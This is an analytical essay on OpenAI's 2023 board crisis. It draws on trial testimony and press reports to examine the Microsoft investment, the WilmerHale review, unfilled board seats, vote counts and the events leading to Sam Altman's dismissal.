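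Sutskever's version adds little to Murati's because he got it from her. He testified that all the screenshots in that part of the memo came from Murati and that he never spoke to Kwon. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the Deployment Safety Board, or whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said. "But back then, I thought I knew it." He said nothing he had learned since had changed his view of what happened, but he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

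That leaves two first-hand witnesses, Toner for what Altman told the board and Murati for what he told her. Kwon's own account of the advice he gave would help show whether Altman's statement to Murati was false. Whether his statement to the board was false depends on whether the rules required a new review for an update to an existing model, and people could honestly disagree about that. Altman told the court that he disagreed with the witnesses who called him dishonest.

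### Microsoft's $10 billion

The outside directors knew about OpenAI's largest transactions because they voted on them. The most important was the January 2023 agreement, under which Microsoft invested $10 billion and gained greater rights to some of OpenAI's intellectual property. The published accounts of the trial record Zilis's vote in favour but not the full tally.

The terms conceded a lot to Microsoft. Fortune (2023), whose reporters had seen documents describing the deal, wrote that Altman and his team would "effectively have to hand over control of OpenAI to Microsoft" until Microsoft had recovered its money and more. Legally, this was an overstatement, because the nonprofit still chose the chief executive and Microsoft had no seat on its board. Zilis had once texted Musk that Microsoft was not in control, though she told the court she did not remember doing so. The crisis of November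 2023 changed her mind. She recalled Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, saying then that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", which she found "terrifying".

The directors generally saw proposals that needed their vote, like the Microsoft and Helion deals. They were much less likely to hear about product launches and safety reviews, which management could handle without them. The chief executive may have resisted oversight, as Toner and McCauley believed, but the pattern could also have arisen because the company was growing fast and nobody had decided what the board needed to be told.

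Schizer criticised Altman's conduct and the board's handling of the Microsoft deal. Musk's side paid him $1,500 an hour, and he based his opinions on facts that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, expected to prove. On those assumptions, he said, OpenAI had departed from customary nonprofit practice in several key areas. He said a board could not accept a chief executive who released a model without a required safety review and falsely said that none was needed, even if the model turned out to be safe. He also said the nonprofit gave up significant value in the 2023 investment, and again in OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, without properly evaluating what it got in return.

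OpenAI's lawyer, Randall Jackson, replied that the nonprofit's stake in the company was now worth an estimated $200 billion. He asked whether a lack of money kept the nonprofit from pursuing any part of its mission. Schizer answered that the nonprofit could have had more money if the board had done its job. Altman supported OpenAI's argument when he testified a few days later, saying "I do not believe I could get $200 billion into a nonprofit" through philanthropy, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

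Neither side fully answered the other's argument. The stake's value in 2026 shows only that the bargain turned out well, since a trustee can sell a house without having it valued and still get a good price. Schizer could not put a value on OpenAI's intellectual property, so he could not show that the nonprofit received too little. Settling the dispute would require knowing what analysis the directors saw before they voted.

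### The WilmerHale review

The only outside investigation of these events with wide access to OpenAI's records began in December 2023. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, two directors who joined after the crisis, chose the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it and oversaw the work (OpenAI, 2023). The firm's lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, executives and the old board's advisers.

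OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's review on 8 March 2024. WilmerHale found that a "breakdown in trust" between the board and Altman had led to his dismissal. It found that the decision had not been prompted by concerns about product safety or security, the speed of research, OpenAI's finances or what it told investors and customers. It also found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" and that they had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond. Taylor told reporters that the review had concluded that the board acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024).

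The finding on product safety is compatible with Toner's testimony about GPT-4. A director can think that a model is harmless and still lose confidence in a chief executive who misreports whether anyone has reviewed it. Toner denied that a technological advance had frightened the board. Schizer drew the same distinction when he said of safety reviews that "what matters is the process issue".

WilmerHale also concluded that the board's public statement of 17 November 2023, in which it said that Altman had not been "consistently candid", accurately gave the directors' reasons. This finding concerns what the directors believed. In its summary, OpenAI did not say whether they were right or mention ChatGPT, the Startup Fund or the Deployment Safety Board. Gerut (2024) noted in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* that the summary did not explain where the loss of trust had come from.

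WilmerHale's inquiry may never have produced a written report, although journalists in 2024 assumed that OpenAI was withholding one. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who investigated Altman for the *New Yorker* in 2026, found that it had not, according to Tech Brew. WilmerHale briefed Summers and Taylor orally, according to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an unsigned summary of their article. Six people close to the inquiry alleged that its design limited transparency and that the investigators at first did not contact some key figures. Sutskever, whom WilmerHale interviewed, said he was too removed from the process to judge its integrity. Zilis told the court that what concerned her "more than anything else" about the aftermath was that, in her view, the firm had not told the public what really happened.

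## Why were the seats vacated in 2023 not filled, and how did that change the votes?

OpenAI's board had nine members at the start of 2023 and six by June. Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd, all outside directors, left within four months of one another, and the remaining six never agreed on a replacement for any of them. Because the board still had only six members in November, four votes were enough to dismiss Altman.

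### Why three directors left

Hoffman was the first to leave OpenAI's board. He announced in March 2023 that he was stepping down to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He had co-founded another AI company, Inflection, which made a chatbot called Pi. According to Axios' *What to know about OpenAI after CEO Sam Altman's bombshell firing*, he also said he intended to invest in companies that could use OpenAI's software.

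Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board* (2023) gave a different account. Unnamed people familiar with the situation said Altman had asked Hoffman to leave and was adamant about it. Hoffman had played down his role at Inflection, telling people he had set it up largely to help his co-founder, Mustafa Suleyman. He declined to comment on the story, and Altman did not respond. Both accounts could be true, since Altman may have insisted because of the conflict and then let Hoffman announce the decision as his own.

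Sources also disagree about when Hoffman left the board. Loeber found a January date on Hoffman's LinkedIn profile and a March date in the press, while OpenAI's tax return gives 6 February. March is probably when his departure became public.

The return lists 25 February as the date Zilis left, about a month before the date in Loeber's timeline. Commentators guessed at the time that she left because of her children with Musk, but her texts from 2023 suggest the reason was his new AI venture. WIRED reported that she left after he launched xAI, which can't be quite right if the return is correct, because Musk did not announce the company until July. She presumably left when word of his plans got out.

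Hurd left on 31 May, according to the return, to run for president. He dropped out of the race in October. A reader who commented on Loeber's essay argued that Hurd had to resign because US charities may not take part in election campaigns, and had found no evidence of any other reason. That rule restricts the charity, not what its directors do in their own time, so he could probably have stayed, though staying would have been awkward for OpenAI.

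### How many votes a decision took

Adding or removing a director required a majority of the board. For other decisions, such as dismissing a chief executive, Delaware law by default requires a majority of the directors present at a meeting. A majority of the board must attend. If every director attends, both rules require the same number of votes. The table uses the departure dates in the tax return.

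| Directors | Period | Votes needed if all attend | Position of a group of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Until 6 February 2023 | 5 | One vote short |
| 8 | 6 to 25 February | 5 | One vote short |
| 7 | 25 February to 31 May | 4 | Just enough |
| 6 | From 31 May | 4 | Just enough |

The number of votes needed fell only once, when the board shrank from eight members to seven. Hurd's departure did not lower it further, but it removed a member who might have supported Altman.

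### The search for new directors

D'Angelo joined the board about two months after Musk left in 2018, but Hoffman's seat stayed empty for nine months in 2023. A few days after Altman's dismissal, the *New York Times* reported that the board had vetted four candidates for one position and could not agree on any of them. It cited two unnamed people familiar with the board's deliberations and did not identify the candidates. It also reported that the stalemate hardened the divide between Altman and Brockman on one side and other directors on the other.

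According to Metz and colleagues, some directors thought Altman was too focused on expansion and wanted to balance growth with safety. That alone could have led to disagreement about candidates, but the directors also had reason to be cautious about any appointment. If Altman, Brockman and Sutskever generally voted together, and D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner did too, neither group could appoint a director without a vote from the other. A seventh director who joined either group would give it four votes out of seven, enough to fill the other empty seats as it liked.

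This explanation depends on how Sutskever would have voted. With his support, the three outside directors would have had four votes out of six and could have filled the seats over Altman's objections. They did not, which suggests either that he still sided with Altman on appointments or that the directors wanted a consensus and never forced a vote. The second is quite plausible, since many boards work by consensus.

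Altman may have had a better chance of filling the seats earlier in the year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI #12* that five of the original nine directors were loyal to Altman, even without counting Sutskever. Mowshowitz thought it astonishingly incompetent of Altman to let three allies leave without replacing them. Until the end of May, Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Hurd were four of the seven directors, so they could have filled a seat if they had agreed on a candidate.

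I'd be wary of calling all three allies. Zilis had complained about how Altman treated the board, and Hoffman apparently left because Altman wanted him to. The two camps are also easier to see in hindsight than they would have been in early 2023, although Metz and colleagues reported that Altman and the board had been bickering for more than a year. By the autumn Altman did see the need for new directors. Several people told Semafor he had been trying to add some in the months before his dismissal.

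### D'Angelo and Poe

While the board was failing to agree on new members, some existing members wanted others to leave. In February 2023 D'Angelo's company, Quora, launched a chatbot service called Poe. Loeber described Poe as partly built on OpenAI's technology and partly in competition with OpenAI. WIRED reported that Brockman testified he had supported removing D'Angelo over this, or at least having him recuse himself from some board business. D'Angelo stayed and was still a director when Brockman testified in 2026.

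Loeber thought that D'Angelo should have resigned when he began working on Poe, because his conflict was more direct than Hoffman's. It is hard to see a principle that would require Hoffman to leave but allow D'Angelo to stay. Hoffman had co-founded and invested in Inflection but, by his own account, was not much involved in it, while D'Angelo ran Quora. The difference may simply be that Hoffman agreed to go. A director who refused to leave could stay unless a majority voted him out, and OpenAI's 2019 rule on conflicts did not apply to competitors.

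Loeber did not accuse D'Angelo of letting the conflict of interest influence his vote to dismiss Altman. Quora might have gained from trouble at OpenAI, but it also relied on OpenAI's models, so it is unclear whether D'Angelo stood to gain or lose commercially from the dismissal.

### Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner and her co-authors published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Toner described it as an academic analysis of how hard it is for the public to understand the intentions of countries and companies that develop AI. Its examples included OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The Decoder (*Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*), the paper criticised the hype that ChatGPT had generated and the "race to the bottom" on safety that it might have started, and praised Anthropic for initially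 holding back its own chatbot, Claude. Local News Matters reported that *Decoding Intentions* also mentioned criticism of OpenAI over "jailbreaks", ways for users to get around a model's safeguards.

Altman met Toner to complain about the paper. In an email to colleagues that the *New York Times* obtained, he wrote that he had reprimanded her and that the paper was dangerous to OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, was investigating the company's use of data. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he added. Toner emailed the other directors about the paper and offered to answer questions, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023).

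Others besides Altman objected. Brockman testified that he supported removing Toner, though he gave no reason. Sutskever said in his October 2025 deposition that he found the article "strange" and that publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He said that "at least at one point" he had supported removing her or asking her to leave. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2023 that Toner's past work at Open Philanthropy also worried people at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy was associated with effective altruism, whose best-known supporter, Sam Bankman-Fried, had just been convicted of fraud.

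A chief executive may reasonably object when a director publicly praises a competitor during a federal investigation, though it may also be reasonable for a charity's director to publish research on the subject she was presumably recruited for. The more serious dispute is over how Altman tried to remove her.

Removing Toner would have taken four of the six votes. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had three, so they would also have needed McCauley's or D'Angelo's. Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, reported that Altman told some directors McCauley had said "Helen's obviously got to go". It also reported that McCauley rejected this description of her view. In Hagey's 2025 account, as summarised by Mowshowitz, Altman said it to Sutskever. If Sutskever believed him, he would have thought there were already enough votes to remove Toner.

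OpenAI told Bloomberg that this account "significantly differs from Sam's recollection of these conversations." A person familiar with Altman's view told the *New Yorker* that Altman admitted he had been "ham-fisted" in trying to remove a director but denied trying to manipulate the board. Altman testified in 2026, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

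During the talks about his return in November 2023, Altman offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views, people familiar with the situation told Bloomberg. The directors worried that an apology for one incident would make that incident look like the only reason they had dismissed him. The offer is only weak evidence that he misrepresented them, because he was bargaining for his job and may have been willing to apologise for a misunderstanding.

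Mowshowitz considers the statement about McCauley a lie, and enough by itself to justify dismissing Altman. It was a lie only if Altman knew it was false. He could have misunderstood, since people often hear more agreement in a private conversation than the other person meant to express. But Bloomberg reported that the directors who compared notes saw the statement as part of a pattern of manipulation.

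If Toner had left, the board would have had five members, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have been a majority. The writer Gwern, quoted in Willison (2023), argued that this was the real purpose of the complaint about her paper. With a temporary majority, Altman could have appointed a director who agreed with him, then more, until he controlled the board permanently. He would have had that majority as long as Sutskever stayed on his side, but this does not establish his motive. In his email about the investigation, Altman gave a different reason, and he could have had both.

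### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever confirmed in his deposition that he had been waiting for a time when the board could replace Altman, which required "that the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam". He said a "sequence of rapid departures" had created that majority, though he no longer remembered who had left. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year but rejected the word "planning" because removal had not seemed feasible.

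If Sutskever counted himself, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, his condition was met when Zilis left in February. He did not act until the autumn, so the number of votes can't fully explain his timing. He probably needed to know that the others shared his doubts, and he had little contact with Toner or McCauley that year. He also supported removing Toner, at least for a time, which is hard to reconcile with a careful plan because she was one of the three directors whose votes he would need.

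Sutskever had a personal grievance by then. According to Hagey, Altman had told both him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, that they could set the direction of OpenAI's research. Mowshowitz's summary of her account says Sutskever began looking for a way to replace Altman around the time of this dispute. Sutskever testified that Altman had told the two men "conflicting things" about how OpenAI would be run. Bloomberg reported that Sutskever's responsibilities shrank in October and that he later appealed to the board.

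The directors had begun discussing whether to remove Altman earlier in the autumn, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, and they had also heard complaints from other senior executives. After Sutskever talked to the three outside directors, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots as evidence. He produced a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He wrote another memo criticising Brockman.

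Sutskever sent the memo about Altman only to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, as a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. He said that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever believed the right response was to dismiss Altman.

Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, by Field, reported that Murati had been complaining about Altman's management since at least September 2022, when she wrote him a list of criticisms. She complained of "constant panic" around projects and people, and asked him to bring concerns directly to her. Toner testified that what Murati and Sutskever told the directors materially added to the directors' own concerns.

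Like the part about GPT-4 Turbo, the memo's claim that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour was secondhand. Sutskever heard it from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, and he did not check it with Lightcap. He named several people the directors might want to interview, but did not know whether anyone had spoken to them. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he hadn't spoken to them himself, he said it hadn't occurred to him.

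Sutskever testified at trial that he had spent about a year collecting evidence for the board, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). That sounds more deliberate than his deposition, in which he described gathering screenshots after a director asked for them. He may have kept some material before that request. Either way, a year would have been long enough to question a few of the witnesses.

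### The vote

On 16 November 2023, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document dismissing Altman and naming Murati interim chief executive, Field reported. The next day, Altman, who was in Las Vegas for a Formula One race, opened a video link in his hotel room, according to *Behind the Scenes of Sam Altman's Wild Ouster From OpenAI*. Sutskever read him a statement saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

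The other four directors did not invite Brockman to the meeting where they decided to remove Altman. They also removed Brockman, the chairman, from the board but asked him to stay at the company. He resigned from the company that day. The four had a majority of the six votes whether or not Brockman and Altman attended, so leaving Brockman out did not change the result.

Sutskever later said the process was "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. But the four directors who voted to remove Altman had a reason to hurry, because if one of them had changed their mind, the vote would have tied three to three and Altman would have kept his job, knowing who had tried to dismiss him.

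### Would one more director have saved Altman?

One more director would not have given Altman enough votes to block his dismissal, because the four directors who voted for it would have been a majority of seven as well as of six. Loeber argued the day after the dismissal that it would have been less likely if even one of the three departed directors had stayed or been replaced, but on the vote count alone, this is wrong. Altman would have needed two more directors, both voting for him, to force a four-to-four tie. Even then, under Delaware's default rule, the four could have won if one of the other four had missed the meeting.

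But an extra director could have mattered in other ways. The four would have had to hide the plan from this person too, or share it and risk a warning to Altman. Semafor suggested that Hoffman had enough stature to stop the dismissal, and because the four had no votes to spare, he would have needed to persuade only one of them. He had long experience of management disputes and might have urged the others to interview the people named in Sutskever's memo, or to hear Altman's side, before they voted.

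Another ally of Altman's on the board would also have made trying to remove him riskier. With six directors, if one of the four who voted against him had changed sides, the vote would have tied and neither group could have removed anyone. With seven, that director and Altman's supporters might have had a majority, which they could have used against the other three.

A seventh director might have made the most difference in October. If the new director had sided with Altman, the two of them, Brockman and Sutskever would have had four of the seven votes, enough to remove Toner without McCauley or D'Angelo. They would have had to act while Sutskever still supported removing her. Six directors would then have remained, and Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley would have been one vote short of the four needed to dismiss Altman in November.

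All this assumes that the extra director would have supported Altman. Hurd's views of him in 2023 are not known. Zilis had her own complaints about him and could have cast the fifth vote against him if she had still been on the board.
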